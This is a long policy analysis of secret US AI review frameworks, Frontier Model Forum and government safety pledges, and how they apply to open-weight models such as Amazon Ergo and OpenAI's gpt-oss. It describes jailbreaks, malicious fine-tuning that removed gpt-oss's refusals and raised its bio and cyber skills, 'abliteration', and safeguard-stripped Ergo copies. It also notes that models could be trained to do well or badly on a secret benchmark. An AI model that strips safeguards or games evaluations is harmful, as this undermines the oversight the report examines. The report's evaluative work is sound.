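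As of 14 October 2026, the latest confirmed position is that a framework exists and its text is secret. The exemption for open models and the plan to end it are well reported but unofficial. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, but the public record doesn't show whether the model was then exempt because it was open, exempt because it was not capable enough, or covered by a revised framework.

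### The dispute over secrecy

Defenders of the secrecy have said that publishing the framework could harm national security and that the document is still changing, Mitchell reported. The national security argument is strong for the benchmark, because developers or foreign governments that knew exactly which hacking tasks the NSA used could train a model to do well or badly on them. It is much weaker for the rest of the framework, such as which kinds of model it covers or how long a review takes. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works." The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified but doesn't require the framework to be secret.

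Criticism came from both parties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the decision to withhold the framework disappointing. Theresa Payton, who was chief information officer in the George W. Bush White House, said nobody had a clear idea what would get a model into trouble. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, requested a copy of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. He argued that the agencies involved cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice confidential, over a final decision like this one.

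Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the August preview, although Nvidia was an exception. A startup planning to publish a powerful model could not look up whether it was exempt, or whether officials had already changed the exemption. Large companies that had attended the meetings could at least ask the officials they had met.

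On 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration urging a much larger federal role. They wanted CAISSI (formerly CAISI) to lead work on measurable safety standards, with universities and other independent testers taking part. Two weeks earlier, Cairncross had warned against going too far in that direction. Cairncross said that once the government is directly involved, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", and that this is hard to reverse (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

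### Is the review really voluntary?

By the time of that warning, the government had already intervened directly in two releases. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice it stopped everyone, because Anthropic had to withdraw the models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. An online service cannot easily check every customer's nationality. By early August, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the Fable ban had ended.

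The legal basis was doubtful. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as a "deemed export", even if nothing leaves the country. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, this concept fits chatbots poorly because the answers a foreign user might get do not exist yet. The Commerce Department's export control bureau has itself said that potential access of this kind is not a release. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead. But in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

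OpenAI's turn came two weeks after Anthropic's, on 26 June, when it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. No law prevented a public release, but OpenAI said it was limiting access at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political-risk firm Stratfor, described OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration. On 8 July *Axios* reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

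Critics concluded that the United States now had, in effect, a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the restricted GPT-5.6 launch, called the testing programme a de facto involuntary system of approval. The progressive Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reached the same conclusion and warned that a president could use secret rules to favour some companies, or even to give one political party early access to a powerful model. Axios' *AI+ Government* used a milder term, "shadow AI policy", for the pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

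The two cases support part of this argument, since they show that the government was willing to restrict a model without a published standard and that OpenAI was willing to delay a launch when asked. This may help explain why industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety problems came to light afterwards.

But both cases happened before the framework was finished, so neither shows what would happen to a company that declined to use it. The Anthropic case is also poor evidence that the government punishes companies for refusing tests. Anthropic had been under a testing agreement with the US government since August 2024, and it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the Commerce Department's action a "standardless export letter" based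 on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. If he is right, Anthropic's cooperation with testers did not protect it.

The review is legally voluntary, but the few companies it is aimed at have good reason to treat it as expected of them. They are not uniformly hostile to government power. In an essay that June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress also accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. Much of the dispute is about who decides, by what standard and with what right of appeal.

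The exemption frees American developers of open-weight models from this informal pressure as well as from the tests, but it may not protect them completely. The reported clause says only that the framework does not restrict open models after release, and the export controls on Anthropic did not depend on the framework. Those controls worked, however, because Anthropic could switch Fable off, which no developer can do to published weights. The government's best chance to influence an open-weight model is therefore before publication. The framework covers that period for closed models, but the version shown to companies in August skipped it for open ones.

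## What have Frontier Model Forum members promised?

Because the US review skipped open models, the checks an American developer makes before publishing weights depend largely on its own promises. Frontier Model Forum members made the most important of these promises outside the Forum, although people often attribute them to it. Companies that join the Forum meet some conditions, pay fees and work together, for example by warning each other about attacks on their models. The clearest promises to test a model before release are in public pledges that members have signed with governments. Many companies outside the Forum have signed the same pledges.

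### The conditions of membership

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still its only members in June 2026, according to its executive director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). Nvidia, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers were not members.

The Frontier Model Forum has three criteria for admitting a company:

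1. The company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
2. It must have a track record on safety. This means publicly acknowledging that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publishing guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must also show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lives, that these reviews can delay or suspend a launch, and that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
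3. It must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

Only the third criterion is worded as a promise about the future. Under the second, a company mostly has to show what it already does, and it decides for itself how dangerous a model must be before a review stops its launch. A company could qualify even if its reviews had never delayed a launch.

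The published criteria include no penalty for a member that stops meeting them and no procedure for expelling one. The board, where members' own representatives sit, would probably decide whether to penalize or expel a member. The Forum is also too small to do much checking itself, and its stated tasks do not include inspecting members' models. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts operating revenue at $3 million for the 2025 financial year, less than a third of CAISI's allocation.

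### Sharing information about threats

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three kinds of information that it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards
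- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or tamper with it
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

If Microsoft discovers a new jailbreak, for example, it can warn Google, which can check whether it works on Gemini. Competitors that exchange information like this risk breaking antitrust law or giving away trade secrets, so the Forum built a legal and technical system for sharing it safely.

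The firmest rule the Forum has described is that a company receiving shared information may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations. The Forum calls the sharing voluntary, and it has not announced any minimum that members must share or any penalty for withholding a serious discovery.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Three months later, the Forum said these exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies. The Forum's own account gives no figures or specific examples. Publishing how many jailbreaks each company had contributed would show whether all six were taking part seriously, and it probably would not help attackers, as publishing the jailbreaks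 themselves would.

The agreement is also not incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies the authorities that something has gone wrong. The Forum wants to keep the two separate because it thinks companies will share less if sharing could oblige them to report to a regulator. That concern is reasonable, but the separation means that governments need other ways to find out about problems, such as the companies' voluntary arrangements with CAISI.

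As of May 2026, only Forum members took part in its information sharing. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, so a developer outside the Forum could miss a useful warning. The Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers and was exploring how to share it with governments.

### Guidance and research

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had released 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports, according to its *Publications*. Their subjects include how to test models for biological and cyber risks, how to secure AI agents, and when to bring in outside assessors.

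These reports offer guidance that members have not promised to follow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), for instance, describes emerging ways of testing for dangerous capabilities across the field. It states that it does not describe any one organisation's methods, so it is not evidence that Amazon or Meta runs a particular test.

The guidance may still influence what companies do. In 2025 the Forum described an emerging industry consensus on the level of biological capability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. It also proposed that companies publish some biological test results, share others only with trusted experts, and keep the rest private. Members don't have to follow such advice, but if they do, outsiders can compare their results more easily.

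The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, which its four founding companies, including OpenAI, and several philanthropic donors set up in 2023. The fund has allocated more than $10 million. One grant went to SecureBio, the non-profit that later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, for a set of 322 questions on practical virology. OpenAI has therefore helped fund an organisation that tests its models. SecureBio is not fully independent of the industry, though this doesn't make its findings wrong.

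### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The Forum's newest project, announced in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, is a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. A jailbreak might get a model to explain something already in textbooks, or to write working attack software. Without a common scale, companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and fix minor problems before serious ones.

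The framework covers only jailbreaks related to hacking. It combines scores in four categories:

- **Capability gain:** how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak.
- **Capability scope:** how wide a range of abilities it unlocks.
- **Ease of deployment:** how easily an attacker can use it.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily someone could find it.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), published on 10 November, likens the framework to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own severity scale when it made Claude Fable 5 available again worldwide. It was developing the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme giving selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could secure their software.

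The Forum calls its version preliminary and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. It also plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. That matters because a common scale is of little use if two companies can reach opposite conclusions with it.

The announcement does not require members to use the scale, publish their ratings or fix a highly rated jailbreak by a deadline. In it, executives from all five members other than Meta praised the framework. Meta's absence alone does not show that it objects.

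### The 2023 White House commitments

The oldest public pledge dates from July 2023, the month the Forum was founded, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six of the seven are now the Forum's members. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

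Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the eight commitments, which are roughly as follows:

1. Carry out red-teaming, using people inside and outside the company.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.
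5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their safety.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

The first commitment, red-teaming, is the main check before release. It is supposed to cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, as well as risks to society and models controlling systems on their own. But the text does not define how much testing is enough, so a company that tested for an afternoon and one that tested for six months could both say they had kept the commitment.

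Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. By their own terms, the commitments therefore did not lapse when Trump replaced Biden. They carry no penalty for breaking them, and the White House created no system for checking whether companies kept them.

### The 2024 Seoul commitments

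Sixteen companies made public promises about safety testing when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. All six Forum members signed, as did some developers outside the Forum, including Mistral, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models.

The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them, and to each publish a safety framework, a document setting out the risks the company considers severe and what it will do about them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how such a framework works. The developer identifies the main dangers and sets a threshold for each, such as a certain level of hacking ability. It then tests whether a model has reached the threshold, and adds safeguards if the model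 could otherwise enable serious harm.

The companies have promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. This is stronger than a promise only to red-team, because it ties release decisions to test results. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether its models have crossed them, and can revise its framework later.

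Every Forum member has kept at least its promise to publish a framework, and each framework treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. The Seoul commitments carry no penalty for ignoring a published framework, although some laws now require certain developers to publish one.

### Which models count as "frontier"?

All of these promises apply to frontier models, but the definitions differ:

| Text | What counts |
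|---|---|
| Forum membership rules | A general-purpose model that outperforms every model in wide use for at least 12 months |
| White House, July 2023 | A model more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples |
| White House, September 2023 | A model more powerful overall than the most advanced one its own developer has made |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models |

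Suppose a company releases its best model yet, but the model is three months behind the industry leader. The model counts as a frontier model under the Forum's definition and the September 2023 definition. The company could reasonably argue that it doesn't count under the Seoul definition, because it doesn't match the most advanced models.

The word "current" in the July 2023 wording is ambiguous. If it refers to the models available that month, almost any serious new model now qualifies, because GPT-4 is long outdated. If it refers to the best models at the time of each release, a new model must surpass them to qualify. The second reading would usually exclude open-weight models, which tend to trail the best closed ones.

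### Have the companies kept their word?

Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether companies had kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had arranged external red-teaming, and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with the other authors.

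The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six Forum members had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Wang and colleagues give the members' average as 74%, but the individual scores in their text average about 77%. The other ten companies averaged 39%.

The results were worse for some of the commitments that matter most for safety. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published evidence of red-teaming that covered all the risks named in the pledge. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that don't make audio or image models received the points automatically.

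A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The scores reflect only what companies had published themselves, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. A company with excellent security would score zero for protecting its weights if it kept that security secret. A company could also earn points for a well-written policy that its staff did not follow.

#### Does belonging to the Forum make companies behave better?

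The gap between members and other companies is large, but there are several reasons to doubt that membership caused it. The most important is that the Forum chooses companies that already have a record on safety. An applicant must have published risk guidelines and a process for reviewing its models, and the study gives points for similar measures. Members would probably have scored well even if joining had changed nothing.

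The companies also differ in size and in what they do. All six members develop frontier models and have the money for large safety teams. The comparison group includes Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which are better known for other software. Some commitments fit such companies badly. For example, a company that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights of its own to protect. Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 43% for the eight that signed in September 2023, and suggested that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Every Forum member belongs to that first group, so it is hard to separate the effect of membership from that of being the kind of company the commitments were written for.

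Inflection, the only one of the first seven companies outside the Forum, scored 37%, far below the other six. This is consistent with membership helping, but one company is too few to show that it does.

The scoring also rewarded membership directly, though this is a smaller problem. One of the 30 questions was whether a company belonged to a group that shares information about risks, and most of the companies that got this point did so because they were in the Forum. The question is worth only about three percentage points, so it explains little of the gap.

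A better test would compare the same companies before and after they joined the Forum. Amazon and Meta would be good candidates because they joined ten months after it was founded, but the study scored each company only once. The Forum may well help its members, for instance by passing on a warning or a better way of testing, but the scores can't show how much.

#### A newer scoring

More recently, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded companies' general safety practices in six areas in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). These grades do not show whether the companies kept the White House commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again came top. Anthropic led in five areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of evaluations.

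All three leaders belong to Forum members, as the 2025 results would suggest. But these companies already led the industry before the Forum could have had much effect on them, so the new grades also do not show whether Forum membership is the cause.

### The September 2026 pledge

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Four of these companies are Forum members. The other two members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign.

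The pledge has four points. First, companies will monitor what their models can do, and whether the models behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies must also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team must make sure these controls work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The pledge also provides for independent audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

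The pledge is voluntary, though its supporters presented it as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The independent audits are potentially the most useful addition. In 2025, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be publicly verifiable, because outsiders could see so little of what companies had done under the 2023 pledge. Audits could provide evidence of what companies do if the auditors are free to report failures and the companies publish the results.

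## Do these promises hold when a developer publishes the weights?

On paper, the promises mostly hold. The White House and Seoul pledges define a frontier model by how capable it is, not by how its developer releases it, so a company that promised to test its frontier models gets no exemption for publishing the weights. But many open-weight models are less capable than the leading models and may fall outside the definitions. Several of the promised safeguards also stop working once someone else has a copy of the weights.

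### Which open-weight models the pledges cover

The Seoul commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. When OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it already had a strong closed model, o3. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, reports that o3 usually did better than the larger gpt-oss model in tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the commitments did not cover gpt-oss. It tested the larger model anyway, but the commitments' wording would let a company keep its best model closed and publish its second best without a clear obligation to assess it.

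Amazon would find it harder to use this argument for Ergo, because it advertised Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model" and its own safety framework applies to the frontier models it develops. Ergo might still fall outside the Seoul definition. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) quotes the Amazon executive Peter DeSantis as saying that Ergo is "not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models".

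One of the 2023 White House commitments does depend on how a model is released. Companies promised to protect *unreleased* weights from theft, so the commitment covers an open-weight model only until the developer publishes the weights. This limit is sensible, since anyone can download published weights. OpenAI (2025) used similar words in a progress report for that February's Paris AI summit, which mentions safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights".

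The September 2026 pledge has a more serious gap. Its signatories, including Meta and Nvidia, promise to monitor their models during deployment as well as training, but a company that publishes weights cannot monitor a copy that someone else runs offline.

### What the safety frameworks require

The company frameworks are more detailed than the pledges. Amazon published its framework for the Paris summit and promised to revisit it at least once a year. It sets a threshold for each of three dangers:

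- **Weapons:** the model could give a non-expert enough help to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Hacking:** the model could enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them.
- **AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

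Before deployment, Amazon tests the limits of what a model can do in these areas. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and tests them too, and senior leaders then decide whether to deploy the model. The rules on thresholds, testing and launch decisions don't mention open-weight models, but the statement that models "may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied" is broad enough to include publishing weights.

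The difficulty is that the framework's examples of safeguards suit a model that Amazon runs itself. Publishing the weights affects each of them differently:

| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Still helps, but others can train the model on the missing material |
| Training the model to behave safely | Lasts until someone trains it away |
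| Filtering requests and answers | Absent unless whoever runs the model adds filters |
| Making the model resist malicious fine-tuning | Becomes much more important |
| Fixing jailbreaks after launch | Does not reach existing copies |

Read literally, the framework is therefore stricter for open weights than for a paid service. A model above a threshold needs safeguards that can, for example, prevent "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". Amazon might manage this on its own service with filters and account bans. It would struggle to show the same for a model that anyone can retrain, so it should not publish the weights of a model above a threshold. Under the framework, Amazon is free to publish models below the thresholds, and Amazon itself decides whether a model crosses one.

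The thresholds for weapons and hacking could also become harder to reach over time. Amazon compares the help a model gives with what people could already get from public research and tools, such as internet search. It does not specify whether other companies' open-weight models count as tools. If they do, each dangerous model that somebody publishes would make the next one look less dangerous.

OpenAI addresses open weights more directly. Its equivalent document, the *Preparedness Framework*, aims to prevent severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. It added a further test for published weights in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), writing that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable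 range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

OpenAI had explained the reason for such caution in a comment to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. It said it had cut off attackers who were using GPT-4 and other models to help with hacking, which it could not have done if the weights had been public.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues thought that developers of earlier open-weight models had relied on the wrong evidence. They wrote that Google and Meta had estimated the possible harms of Gemma and Llama 3 by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. This is a competitor's brief summary of releases from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the full range of tests Google and Meta ran. But the criticism of refusal rates is sound, because they measure the model as released, and an attacker can change it.

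The OpenAI researchers therefore took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That limit is sensible because anyone who could build such a model would gain much less from downloading gpt-oss.

The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, using problems from each field and tools such as a web browser. They called this "malicious fine-tuning" and did not release the resulting models. OpenAI's framework also tracks whether a model could improve itself, but the researchers left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that respect.

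They compared the altered models with o3 and with three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. These were the main results:

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
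| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |
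| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

The long-answer test shows why the researchers distrusted refusals. The public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above human experts, whose level the researchers put at roughly 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

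Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's performance on hacking tests. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing rarely helped. Most failures came more from trouble working independently than from gaps in security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, used its tools poorly and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

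OpenAI used these results to decide whether gpt-oss reached "High", a danger level in its framework. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High in biology, chemistry or hacking. The researchers also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a little risk, and OpenAI released it.

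#### How independent was the review?

Outsiders can test an open-weight model before its release, as happened with gpt-oss. SecureBio, the non-profit that tested GPT-6.2 Astra a year later, ran the four outside biology tests jointly with OpenAI and finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. OpenAI then had time to test those two models itself and use the results in its decision on gpt-oss, so SecureBio did its work while the gpt-oss weights were still private.

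The outside reviewers whom Wallace and colleagues single out for thanks are SecureBio, the evaluation non-profit METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. None is part of a government, so the case does not show that a government institute had the same access. Nor was their feedback an approval of the release, which was OpenAI's decision. But the case does show that early access is practical. If OpenAI could arrange it with a non-profit, a developer could arrange it with the British institute or CAISI. One such arrangement would disprove the claim that institutes never see open-weight models before release.

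#### How convincing are the results?

The researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way as gpt-oss or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. If anything, the comparison therefore overstated the danger gpt-oss added, which strengthens the finding that it added little.

The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High is less certain, because a better-prepared attacker might have drawn more capability out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training material was limited and, for instance, included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. They used fairly simple tools, and thought that training the model on a large body of additional text might bring out more knowledge. Some of their results were too noisy for reliable close comparisons.

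The altered gpt-oss may also have been only slightly below OpenAI's threshold for High in biology. It did about as well on SecureBio's tests as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. But OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology and chemistry.

OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge by filtering dangerous material out of its training data and roughly halving the text from several biological datasets. The researchers compared it with o4-mini, a closed model trained without this reduction. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. So this relatively mild reduction gave little protection, though a more thorough one might work better.

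A more basic problem is that the argument for release depends partly on what others have already published. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer could truthfully report a small added risk, and after ten releases the public could have a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues recognised this and recommended judging a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds. They also expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High, and thought that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to make models resist harmful fine-tuning.

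### Amazon's Ergo

Ergo is much more capable than gpt-oss was, so the hacking threshold matters more for it. In benchmark results that Amazon published at launch, Ergo beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all four public programming tests, scoring 46.2 against 13.1 on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0. GPT-5.5 completed one of the British institute's simulated attacks in the spring of 2026. The programming results do not show that Ergo could do the same, because programming and hacking are different skills. But the two skills overlap enough that gpt-oss's harmlessness is not a good reason to assume Ergo is harmless.

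Amazon's framework calls for an assessment of this kind of ability before launch. Earlier in the year, the company had published such an assessment for a closed model, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). The framework also commits Amazon to publishing information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model, for example in a model card.

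However, an evaluation designed for Nova 2.0 Lite would not be enough for Ergo. The framework requires Amazon to find the limits of what a model can do, but does not specify that testers must fine-tune it as an attacker would. That omission is reasonable for a closed model, since outsiders never get the weights. But testing a maliciously fine-tuned version is the most important part of evaluating Ergo, and the benchmark table in Amazon's announcement, which covers programming, science and office work, is not a substitute.

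Ergo's licence forbids users from deliberately getting round the model's safeguards, but the day after release, Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, the site where Amazon published the weights. Anyone using them breaks the licence. Amazon could take legal action against a company that did so openly, but a criminal running a copy in private has little reason to comply.

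These versions do not prove that Amazon broke its promises, because the framework requires extra safeguards only for a model that reaches a threshold, and Ergo may be below all three. But they suggest that Amazon could not rely on trained refusals like Ergo's if it ever published a model above a threshold. The framework describes Amazon's models as resistant to malicious fine-tuning by customers, but someone with the weights can try as many methods as they like without Amazon seeing the attempts.

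Amazon also leaves much of the work after publication to its customers. Millward reported that those who download, fine-tune or host Ergo are responsible for evaluating and safeguarding their own versions. A bank adapting Ergo for its own staff can reasonably be expected to do this because it knows how it will use the model, but the arrangement does not address people who want a dangerous version.

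The smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes, and according to Cornelißen it needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type. The cost of this hardware would stop most individuals from running Ergo at home, but not the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study, who could rent the chips.

### Developers outside the Forum

Some developers outside the Frontier Model Forum have made the same public promises as its members. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, so these promises also apply to companies outside the United States and to developers of open-weight models.

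Whether their latest models count as "frontier" under those commitments is less clear, because the answer depends on the test. Amazon's launch comparison included models from both companies alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2:

| Test | Z.ai's GLM 5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 87.4 | 86.7 | 84.4 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 69.5 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
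| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 30.2 | 15.8 | 69.9 |

Z.ai and Mistral could cite the last row to argue that their models are nowhere near the frontier, while a critic could use the first to argue that they have reached it. A test of hacking or biological knowledge would better indicate whether a model needs a safety assessment, but a developer has to run the assessment to get those results.

Nvidia was not among the original Seoul signatories, though it signed the 2023 and 2026 pledges. A safety document for one of its small open-weight Nemotron models describes tests for harmful content. Nvidia required an overall score of at least 95% across 13 categories, with no failures involving sexual content about minors. It also reviewed every answer about suicide and self-harm, and ran the tests with the model's reasoning mode on and off.

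These checks are useful to a business that wants to use the model in a customer-service chatbot. They measure how the model behaves as Nvidia released it, and Wallace and colleagues considered that kind of evidence insufficient for open weights. A small model may not be capable enough to justify an expensive study of malicious fine-tuning, but the case for such a study is much stronger with a model the size of Ergo or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

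The common claim about open-weight models is much more accurate for Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. None of them was an original Seoul signatory, and none signed the White House commitments or the September 2026 pledge. They may still have duties under Chinese law and industry agreements. But if Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro without assessing them, it broke none of these international promises.

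## What do the institutes test when a model's weights are public?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government institute can test the model without asking anyone's permission. CAISI did this with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers without using Z.ai's service, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). UK AISI also avoided the developers' services when it studied GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

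A closed model's developer can act on pre-release test results before launch, but an open-weight model's developer may not learn of a test until the institute publishes it. Results for an open-weight model are therefore mainly useful to companies deciding whether to use it, security teams deciding how quickly to fix their systems, and officials who want to know how far it is behind the best closed models.

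Testers who have downloaded a model's weights can remove its refusals without the developer's help, for example by "abliteration", which alters the weights to suppress the model's tendency to refuse. CAISI chose not to do this with GLM-5.2. Its safeguard results show how much help people could get just by typing requests, and CAISI called them a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

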